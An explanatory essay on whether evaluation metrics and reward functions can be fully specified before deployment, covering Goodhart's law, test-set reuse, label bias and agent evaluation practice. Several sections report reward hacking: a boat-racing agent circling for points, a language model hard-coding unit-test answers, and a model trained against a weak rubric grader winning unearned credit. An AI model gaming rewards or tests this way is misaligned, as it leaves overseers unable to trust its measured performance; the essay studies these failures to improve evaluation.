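# Can evaluation metrics and reward functions be fully specified before deployment?

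## What is specified, and when it can be revised

An evaluation metric is a rule that scores a machine-learning system's outputs so that people can judge the system. A reward function is a rule that assigns numbers to what a system does, and training adjusts the system to increase those numbers. Whoever writes either rule has to state what counts as good behaviour in a form that a computer or a human grader can apply case by case. This takes one line for some tasks, but for others, such as giving medical advice or calming an angry customer, the people who commission the system may disagree about what good behaviour is, or may recognise bad behaviour only when they see it. People disagree about how much of the rule those commissioning it can settle before deployment, when the system goes into real use.

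### Scoring a system

A spam filter has one of the simplest metrics, the share of emails it sorts correctly out of a thousand that people have already labelled.

Evaluation is more complicated for agents, which are language models that take several steps with tools to complete a task, such as looking up an order and then issuing a refund. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation, or eval, as a set of test tasks together with the rules for grading the results. A grader is the code, model or person that scores one aspect of an output. The transcript is the full record of one attempt, including tool calls and intermediate results. An agent's transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only the closing message will miss this error, which a database query would reveal.

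Code is poor at judging whether a reply was kind, so a human or a model grades that using a rubric, a written list of criteria. In one of the guide's examples, a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The rubric covers whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the company's actual policy. Separate code checks confirm that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through and was no more than $100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. Unlike the $100 limit, "showed empathy" can mean different things to different graders, and Anthropic advises teams to calibrate model graders against human experts.

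### Rewarding a system

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that earns 1 point for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, so it gets 4 for cleaning the attic and the kitchen.

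Longer tasks pay out at many steps, so the standard objective adds the payments up. Training looks for the policy, meaning the rule by which the system picks its actions, with the highest expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the designer cares about has to be included in $r_t$. If the robot's owner cares about broken vases but the reward function omits them, a broken vase doesn't change $J$.

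Often nobody can write $r_t$ by hand. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements and supplies the reward. For example, people might repeatedly pick the more polite of two draft emails declining an invitation. After training on enough of these choices, the reward model can score a new draft on its own. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the usual next step in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*: developers train the language model to raise that score, minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of itself. For code and mathematics, developers can often skip the reward model and give the reward when a program passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of what the code does) or when the final answer is right. With a reward model, designers don't have to write out what they want, but their wishes are then expressed through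 thousands of comparisons, which also reflect the lapses and habits of the people who made them.

### One test in two roles

Developers can use the same test to evaluate a system or to train it. HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 health prompts with expert-annotated rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, a 2026 paper on rubric-based training, used 4,000 of the prompts for training and kept the other 1,000 for evaluation. Developers can turn a rubric into a reward with simple arithmetic. They give each criterion a weight, have a model mark each one as met or not, and divide the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

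A grading error does more damage in training than in evaluation. If a grader wrongly gives credit one time in ten, evaluation scores will be somewhat too high. In training, undeserved credit also makes the output that earned it more likely next time, so the errors accumulate as the system learns to produce such outputs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using GPT-4o-mini as a small, cheap grader. Before training, it wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria, judged against the majority view of three stronger models. They then trained a model against that grader and, every 25 steps, examined the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these (by weight) at the start of training and 65% at the end.

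The 10% figure covers all criteria and the 39% figure covers only newly credited ones, so the two are not directly comparable, but the 39% and 65% figures are. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. The three reference models can be wrong too, but the same problem appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in training. With the weaker grader, performance there peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

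### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, such as closed tickets for satisfied customers or passing tests for working software. Goodhart's law, which goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 article on monetary policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. In ordinary use, the amount of bleach the robot uses may track how much cleaning it does. But if designers reward the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain, and bleach use would then no longer indicate how much it cleaned.

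The best-known case comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts how the company's researchers put the game into an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect racing, and then trained an agent on that score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains the points as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to make the real goal easier to learn. Here the shaping reward changed which behaviour scored best, so finishing the race was no longer the best strategy.

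Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a reward or grader without doing what the designer intended. Language models do this too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the example of a model hard-coding the answers that a set of unit tests expects.

Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so far that the true objective gets worse. Typically both rise at first, then the true objective levels off or falls while the proxy keeps rising. A developer who watches only the proxy would miss this, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system against human judgements not used in training.

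### What "fully specified" can mean

Someone who says that a reward can be fully specified may mean only that a correct rule exists. Much of reinforcement learning assumes this through the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what conditions goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the assumptions the field should relax. Whether a correct rule exists largely depends on what the rule is required to do, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise ties the answer to the meaning of "goals and purposes". Skalse and colleagues cite two earlier results. The first is that for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes that behaviour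 the best one. The second is that rewards that depend only on the current situation and action cannot reproduce every ranking of behaviours from best to worst.

Knowing that a suitable rule exists may not help the designer much. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that for a robot with imperfect sensors, some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it is often too complicated to use. A more demanding claim is that someone can write the rule down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, approach this through the economics of contracts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties do not mean to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Contracts have such gaps because their drafters can't foresee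 everything, because more drafting costs more than it seems worth, and because courts can't verify some conditions. The paper finds parallels to all three in reward design. It adds a case in which the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

The most modest claim is that the written rule is good enough for its purpose despite its gaps. If the owner of the cleaning robot now values all three rooms equally, a reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen but never gives a higher score to a result the owner likes less. A reward that counts only the attic can make that mistake, because it gives 1 point for a clean attic and nothing for a clean bedroom and kitchen together, even though the owner would prefer the second result. Omissions as harmless as the missing kitchen are rare once the range of possible behaviour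 widens, and proofs about proxies make this precise. Whether a rule is good enough also depends on its purpose, since a score that is adequate for comparing two finished systems may fail when a system is trained for thousands of steps to increase it.

### Three kinds of revision

The pea contract also illustrates three reasons to revise a specification. If the seller delivers rotten peas and asks for the $200, the buyer will object that the deal was always for edible peas, and new wording would correct a rule that failed to express what the parties meant. If the hurricane comes and neither side had considered one, they have to decide something new and add a criterion for it. If the buyer later wants beans instead, the buyer's preferences have changed, and the original contract had no error.

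The researchers wanted the boat to race both before and after the experiment, so the reward needed repair. Missing criteria are harder to spot. Anthropic warns that a team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything, because no test covers the questions it should answer from what it already knows. Better grading doesn't supply missing criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against their stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without a rubric preferred the original. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness and conciseness declined. Goals can also change, as when a company raises its refund limit from $100 to $150 and has to update a check that was right the day before.

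A team might revise a metric after launch to repair faulty drafting, to add a criterion it had missed, or because it changed its mind. More careful drafting can prevent the first kind of revision and might prevent the second, but it won't prevent the third. A report that a team changed its metric after launch, without the reason, is therefore weak evidence on whether the team could have written the metric properly beforehand.

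Some real cases are hard to classify. On a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. The grading rule needs repair if the test's designers wanted agents to do whatever served the traveller, but the fail was correct if they wanted agents to keep to the spirit of the policy.

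### Before outputs, before release, after release

Designers can settle a good deal before anyone has seen an output, using the product requirements and their own foresight. For example, two engineers may interpret the same specification differently in an edge case, and writing a test forces them to choose one interpretation.

Once a system runs, but before its release, developers can read transcripts, have a second model play the customer, and let colleagues try to break the system. OpenAI's researchers found the boat race fault at this stage, in their own experiment. The stage can be long because a rubric that fits an early version's outputs may miss behaviors that appear only after further training.

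After release come live monitoring, complaints and real usage that no one simulated. By then the problems have reached users.

Some studies report criteria drift, in which grading outputs leads people to change their grading criteria. This is evidence against finishing the rule before any output exists. It does not by itself show that deployment is needed, because a developer can generate and grade outputs in private. Showing that deployment is needed would require failures that testing before release could not reasonably have exposed, perhaps because they depend on what real users ask for or on how people adapt to the system.

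Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", while others see a bad objective as a designer's mistake that more care would have prevented. Anthropic tells teams to write evals for planned capabilities before any agent can pass them, and also calls an eval suite a "living artifact" that needs ongoing attention.

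## How supervised learning fixes its metrics, and when it has changed them

In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answer, such as card transactions that a bank has confirmed as fraudulent or legitimate. If developers can fully specify a metric before seeing any output in any setting, they should be able to in this one, because the right answers exist before the model does.

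### The standard procedure

A developer first chooses a metric, such as the share of transactions the model classifies correctly, then randomly splits the labelled examples into a training set and a held-out test set. The model learns from the training set, and the developer scores the final model once on the test set. A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so only the held-out examples give a fair idea of how it will do on new cases from the same source.

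Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard guarantee behind this. If a developer picks $k$ models without looking at the $n$ test examples, the probability that the test set misjudges the error rate of any of them by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^{2} n}$$

With 10,000 test examples, the chance that a single model's test score is off from its true value by more than two percentage points is at most 0.07%. If the developer tests 100 models, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most 6.7%. These bounds no longer apply once the developer has used test results to decide what to try next.

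Choosing the metric after seeing the results causes a similar problem. If a developer trains five models and scores each with four metrics, some of the twenty scores will look good by luck. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon about jelly beans, in which testing enough colours for a link with acne eventually produces one that passes the usual 5% significance threshold. With twenty independent tests and no real link, the chance of at least one pass is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The developer's twenty scores are not independent, so the risk is lower, but reporting whichever metric came out best will still tend to overstate how good the model is.

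A developer who realises that accuracy was the wrong measure can still choose another one and score the model on fresh labelled examples. But those examples cost money, which gives developers a reason to keep their original metric.

### A fraud detector

In a hypothetical example, a bank tests a classifier on 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are fraudulent. The classifier flags 200 transactions, and 80 of those are fraudulent.

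| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all transactions that the classifier labels correctly, here (80 + 9,780) / 10,000, or 98.6%. A program that always answers "no fraud" scores higher, at 99.0%, but detects no fraud. Accuracy counts every error equally, and fraud is so rare that missing all of it barely lowers the score.

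Precision is the share of flagged transactions that really are fraud, and recall is the share of fraud that the classifier flags. F1 combines them in a kind of average, the harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{80}{200} = 0.40, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.40 \times 0.80}{0.40 + 0.80} \approx 0.53$$

The program that always answers "no fraud" has a recall of zero, so these metrics show that it fails. But to decide whether the classifier is worth running, the bank also needs to know how much each kind of error costs. Suppose a missed fraud costs 500 and a false alarm costs 10, the price of a phone call to the customer. The classifier's errors then cost 20 × 500 + 120 × 10 = 11,200, compared with 50,000 for doing nothing, so the bank puts it into use.

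Some months later, the bank finds that customers whose cards it wrongly blocks often move to a competitor, so a false alarm really costs 400. On the same 10,000 transactions, the classifier now costs 20 × 500 + 120 × 400 = 58,000, which is worse than doing nothing. It prevents 80 × 500 = 40,000 in losses and raises 120 false alarms, so it breaks even at about 333 per false alarm.

Most classifiers give each transaction a score and flag those above a threshold, so the bank can keep the model and raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 60 transactions, of which 50 are fraud. This setting costs 25,100 when a false alarm costs 10, more than twice as much as the original setting, and 29,000 when a false alarm costs 400, half as much as the original.

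The table listed both possible errors before training began. Andrew Ng, in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, likewise notes that a binary classifier can go wrong in only a few ways, though he adds that developers sometimes tune the metric even there. The bank misjudged the cost of one error. A customer survey or a small pilot might have revealed the mistake before launch, so the example doesn't show that full deployment was necessary, though a bank could plausibly learn of it from closed accounts.

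### What repeated use does to a test set

Developers usually score a model more than once. On Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, teams submit predictions repeatedly and see a public score each time. The metric stays the same, but the scores can become less trustworthy as teams adapt their models to the test examples used for the public score. Kaggle therefore reserves the rest of the test data for the final ranking.

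Blum and Hardt show how far this could go with an attack that uses no machine learning. The attacker submits $k$ random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least as well as chance, and takes a majority vote of them on each item. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The final list's apparent advantage over chance grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels used for scoring, so four times as many submissions roughly double it. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, the leaderboard used 4,000. The attacker's final list scored much better than chance on those but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

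The Ladder, the simple defence that gives the paper its name, shows a new score on the leaderboard only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. An attacker therefore learns nothing from small lucky fluctuations. The worst-case error grows with $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$, so even a very large number of submissions does limited damage. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like this rule is inevitable. It also finds that if an entrant opens many accounts, the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

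Real competitors do much less harm than this attacker. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found little overfitting. The Ladder's ranking differed from Kaggle's by a few swaps in the top ten, none of them statistically significant. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than one hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because someone who uses the test set only to check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best is unknowingly following the Ladder's rule.

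### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers used the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, for almost a decade, much longer than a Kaggle contest lasts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined the effects of this reuse. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, with pictures from the same sources and the same instructions for labellers. They then ran a decade's worth of existing models on the new sets.

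Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the model with the best original score dropped from 83% to 72%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the order of the models hardly changed. If reuse of the old test sets, the obvious explanation, had caused the drops, gains on the new images should instead have shrunk for the newest models, which had been through the most rounds of tuning. This design can't rule out that reuse contributed about the same amount to every model's drop.

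Recht and colleagues instead blamed pictures that were slightly harder to classify. To check, they drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, varying how many crowd workers had to agree that a picture matched its label. The labels were correct in all three. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2 points higher on the set with the most agreement and 12 points lower on the set with the least.

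Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop to a subtle error in how the team had matched new pictures to old ones. The team had matched them by the share of workers who accepted each picture, but usually only about ten workers had judged each one. With so few workers the share is noisy, and the new pictures came from a pool with more doubtful ones, so some doubtful pictures passed as clear ones by luck. The paper compares this to flipping many fair coins ten times each, where a few will land heads every time and look rigged until someone flips them again. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture, the workers accepted the old ones 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After they corrected for the error, 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point ImageNet drop remained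 unexplained.

So ImageNet accuracy was a good way to decide which of two models was better, and researchers could use it for years without revising it. But a score of 83% was a much weaker basis for promising a customer that a model would be right 83% of the time, because the score depended heavily on how the benchmark's creators had picked their pictures.

### Health cost in place of health need

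The metric compares predictions with labels, so it can't be used to detect that the labels record the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, although the health systems wanted to find those with the greatest health needs.

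Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally ill on average. In symbols, with $H$ for health and $R$ for the risk score:

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

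This failed badly. At the 97th percentile of the score, above which the hospital automatically picked patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The reason was that unequal access to care led the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year).

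The study's best-known figure is a simulated rise in Black patients' share of those automatically selected, from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. The rise shows how large the problem was, not the effect of a new label.

The researchers also retrained the algorithm with a new label that combined health and cost, and bias fell by 84%, according to the trade publication HealthExec. Bias here means how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same risk score, as NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains.

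This was a repair in the sense of the pea contract, because nobody's goal had changed and the label had never captured it properly. The repair came after health systems had started using the software to pick patients. The researchers found the fault using diagnoses, laboratory results and self-reported race, all from ordinary hospital records, and a developer with access to such records could have made the same comparison before selling the product. But someone would have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. More testing against the cost label would not have helped, because cost looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy.

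### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even with the right label, a test score may not show how a model will behave in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same test score. The developer gets one of them more or less at random.

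D'Amour and colleagues use the example of a simple epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an infectious period of $D$ days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only that rate. For instance, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 20$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the model predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 58% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs of forecasts that fit the same early data but have peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

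They found the same thing in image recognition. They trained one standard model on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's starting values, among other things. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% on the usual test set, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on the usual test set were of little or no use in predicting which copies would do better on corrupted images.

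The performance of ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. A model that classifies skin conditions showed signs of the same problem with one skin type, though D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory. Language models trained to judge the similarity of two sentences all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the usual test, but when the researchers compared each model's association of professions with women to real employment figures, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

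This differs from the health-cost case, where training on cost would push any accurate model towards the same fault. The paper gives another example like the health-cost case, a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. With underspecification, a good model may be among the candidates, but the metric can't distinguish it from the others.

All of these results come from stress tests, which stand in for conditions a model might meet in use. D'Amour and colleagues didn't follow patients or clinics, so the study doesn't show how much harm such differences cause in practice. Developers can run stress tests before release, but a team has reason to collect photographs from a new camera and add a second score only if it knows that clinics will buy that camera.

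### The classic picture today

Statisticians wanted test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." He argues that they worked because researchers mainly needed rankings, which carry over to new data far better than accuracy figures do. For example, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset meant to match ImageNet in size but resemble it as little as possible otherwise. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

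Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. These models train on huge amounts of web text, so evaluators often can't tell whether a model's training data included something close to the test. A worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. To correct for this, Hardt suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Many language-model benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change which models rank highest.

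*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) treats leakage, where test material reaches the model in advance, as the field's most important pitfall. It recommends time-limited competitions with a steady supply of new tasks. This would mainly change the test data, since organisers would still need to write an objective scoring function before each competition. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new algorithm is still justified largely by beating the best existing score on a relevant benchmark.

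For contests between models, then, the classic picture was mostly true. Researchers could choose accuracy at the start, keep it for years and trust the ranking it produced. For products, it was true only of the formula. The bank's cost per false alarm, the health system's label and the clinic's cameras are as much a part of the metric as the formula, and developers can easily get them wrong even when every possible answer is known in advance. Someone who thought to check could have found most of these mistakes before release. Such checks are easier in supervised learning than for agents, because a classifier that can only answer "fraud" or "no fraud" can't give a new kind of answer.

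## What builders of language-model agents report

Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning through his company DeepLearning.AI, advises developers to build a quick prototype of an agent, look through a handful of its outputs by hand, and only then decide what to measure. His October 2025 letter to readers, *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, gives the example of an agent that enters invoices into a company's accounts. Such an agent can go wrong in far more ways than a fraud classifier. It might misread the due date or the total, confuse the payer's address with the supplier's, record the wrong currency, or call the wrong function in the accounting software so that verification fails. Ng finds that he adjusts evaluations for agents more often than the metrics for supervised learning.

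Ng wrote his list without showing any agent's output, so an experienced developer can evidently foresee many failures, and a bookkeeper could probably add a few more. But neither can tell in advance which of these errors a particular agent will make often enough to justify a test.

An agent also works in several steps, and a bad result can start at any of them. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. Ng's follow-up letter, *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, describes an agent that writes search queries, runs them, picks sources and writes a report. If the report is poor, the developer reads the record of each step to find where the agent did worse than a person would have.

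Ng adds that teams now rearrange such steps much more often than they did with older machine-learning systems. For example, a team might have used one model to remove adverts and menus from web pages before another model read them, then dropped that step once better models could read the raw pages. The team would then have no use for a metric for the cleaning step, but could still use one for the final report.

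### Evals first or errors first

Husain and Shankar (2025) go further than Ng. Hamel Husain, a consultant, and Shreya Shankar, a researcher, teach a course on evals together. In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, they answer "Generally no," defining the practice as writing automatic evaluators before building a feature. They argue that a language model can fail in endless ways, so developers who write evaluators first waste effort on errors they have only imagined. They make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as a rule never to mention competitors.

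Anthropic's guide, published in January 2026, recommends eval-driven development. Anthropic argues that product requirements translate easily into test cases early in a project, whereas a team that waits has to infer its success criteria from a live system. The company also builds some features as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. Evals with low pass rates are useful for this because the company can run them on each new model to see which bets were right.

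But the guide also tells teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can't collect before the agent exists. Anthropic began developing Claude Code, its coding agent, by making quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for more complex ones such as over-engineering.

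Part of this dispute is only about what counts as an eval. Suppose a shop wants its support agent to cancel orders. Anthropic would have the team write a task in advance and check that the right order in the database ends up cancelled. This fits Husain and Shankar's exception, since everyone knows what a cancelled order looks like. Ng's two letters are also compatible. In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (April 2025), he complained that teams add automated evals too late because they imagine having to prepare 100 or 1,000 examples. He suggested starting with about five rough ones, which a team can do the day after it builds a prototype.

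The two sides do disagree about qualities such as tone or helpfulness. In *AI Evals*, their longer collection of advice on hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar warn that writing a detailed rubric before reading outputs can lead reviewers to focus on its items and overlook other problems. In one example, a support agent passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires, and the reviewer notices how frustrating customers find this only after reading several conversations. Anthropic expects writing tests early to help, because a team that tries to write one will discover that its requirements are vague.

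Descript, which makes video-editing software, told Anthropic that it built its evals around three demands: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. A team could write these down on the first day of a project, but "do it well" is of little use to a grader without more detailed criteria. Descript first graded outputs by hand, then moved to model graders with criteria from its product team.

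Anthropic and hamel.dev also give different advice about tests that an agent always passes. Anthropic moves them into a regression suite, a set of tasks whose pass rate should stay close to 100%, and runs it continuously to catch any decline. hamel.dev recommends running such tests less often or retiring them, starting with the expensive ones. Anthropic's advice seems better for a database check that costs almost nothing to run, but a test that needs a large model to judge every answer is harder to justify if it hasn't failed in a year.

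### What graders can fix in advance

Developers can often write a code grader before any output exists. The recorded total either matches the total on the invoice or it doesn't, and the team can test the check with a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail. The usual mistake is to make the check too strict. A string comparison might reject "14 March 2026" because the answer key has "2026-03-14", and an Anthropic researcher found that CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents, matched numbers too exactly, among other faults.

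Some developers also check that the agent called its tools in a particular order. Anthropic found this too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. The company usually prefers to grade the result.

A model grader is harder to finish early. Developers can write its instructions at any time, but checking its verdicts requires outputs that a person has already judged. hamel.dev recommends that a trusted expert label 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure. The developer puts 10 to 20% of them in a training set, whose examples the grader's instructions may quote, uses 40 to 45% to improve those instructions, and holds out the rest for one final test, as in supervised learning. A team therefore can't validate a model grader until its system, or a similar one, has produced outputs to grade.

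A team using human graders can decide in advance who has the final say and what form the verdict takes. Husain and Shankar favour a single expert who answers pass or fail. They argue that people disagree about the difference between scores of 3 and 4. Anthropic's test for a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

The standards people use to judge outputs can shift, as studies of criteria drift have found. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain (2025) describes working with Phillip Carter of the software company Honeycomb on a feature that writes database queries. After reading the model's reasoning, Carter realised that "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases." Most teams nevertheless rely on human judgement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study from UC Berkeley and other institutions, surveyed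 86 practitioners with deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams in depth. It found that 74% of the agents depended primarily on human evaluation.

A team also has to choose how to count repeated attempts, whatever grader it uses, because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in three tries, but only a 42% chance of three successes in a row. Counting at least one success suits a coding tool whose user can pick the best of three suggestions, while a customer-service agent that has to be right every time should be judged on consecutive successes. This choice depends on the product, so the team can make it before seeing any output.

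### Error analysis step by step

Error analysis is the method that Husain and Shankar want teams to use before they write evaluators. It means reading outputs, naming what went wrong and counting each kind of failure. hamel.dev describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Collect about 100 varied transcripts from real use. If there are none yet, make up user requests and run them through the system.
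2. Have someone who knows the subject read at least 30 of them and write free-form notes on anything that seems wrong. Beginners should note only the first failure in each transcript, since later ones may follow from it.
3. Group similar notes into categories and count the failures in each.
4. Keep reading until new transcripts stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing ones.

A language model can help with the grouping and search for similar cases, but only after the first 30, because early suggestions might bias the reader. The notes should also include problems that aren't the model's fault. For example, if an agent tells a customer that a parcel has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader should note the missing link even if the agent couldn't fetch one.

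After the count, the team makes the easy fixes. If customers want short answers and nobody told the model to be brief, the team should change the instructions before it builds a grader for brevity. It should build expensive graders only for failures that persist after these fixes.

Husain describes how the team at Nurture Boss, a company that makes an AI assistant for apartment rentals, identified the assistant's most common problems. The team put conversations in a spreadsheet, wrote notes beside them, had a language model propose categories, and counted the problems in each. Conversation flow, failure to hand over to a human, and rescheduling accounted for over 60% of all problems. The assistant got dates wrong 66% of the time when people said things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now." The team wrote tests for date handling and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%.

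Husain contrasts this with starting from ready-made metrics. He has seen teams celebrate a 10% rise in a "helpfulness score" while their users still struggled with basic tasks.

Nurture Boss might well have found its problem with dates before it had real users. "Two weeks from now" is an ordinary thing to say when booking a viewing, and a colleague could have hit the problem by typing in twenty requests. Husain used invented requests more systematically for Rechat, whose assistant serves real-estate agents. His team combined features such as property search with situations such as "no matches" and customers such as a relocating family, then had a model write a request for each combination. He says this helped them fix problems before they reached users. According to hamel.dev, however, invented requests can't show how common a failure is in real use. A team can therefore learn a lot before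 release about what might go wrong, but much less about which failures matter most.

### The invoice agent worked through

Suppose a team builds a prototype of Ng's invoice agent and checks how it handled 20 real invoices. Twelve entries are right. Four have the wrong due date, each time because the agent read 03/04 as 4 March when the supplier meant 3 April. Two have the supplier's address in the payer's field, one lists the amount in US dollars instead of Canadian, and one never reached the accounts because the agent called the wrong function.

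The agent's instructions had no rule for reading dates, so the team adds one. The team then writes the graders. A bookkeeper types in the correct values from each invoice, and code compares the agent's dates, totals, currencies and addresses with them. A database query checks that each invoice has produced exactly one new record. The agent also has to write a note when an invoice doesn't match its purchase order. A model grades whether the note explains the mismatch, after the team has checked the model's grades against the bookkeeper's. Version 1 passes 90 of the 100 invoices in the finished suite, and the company releases it.

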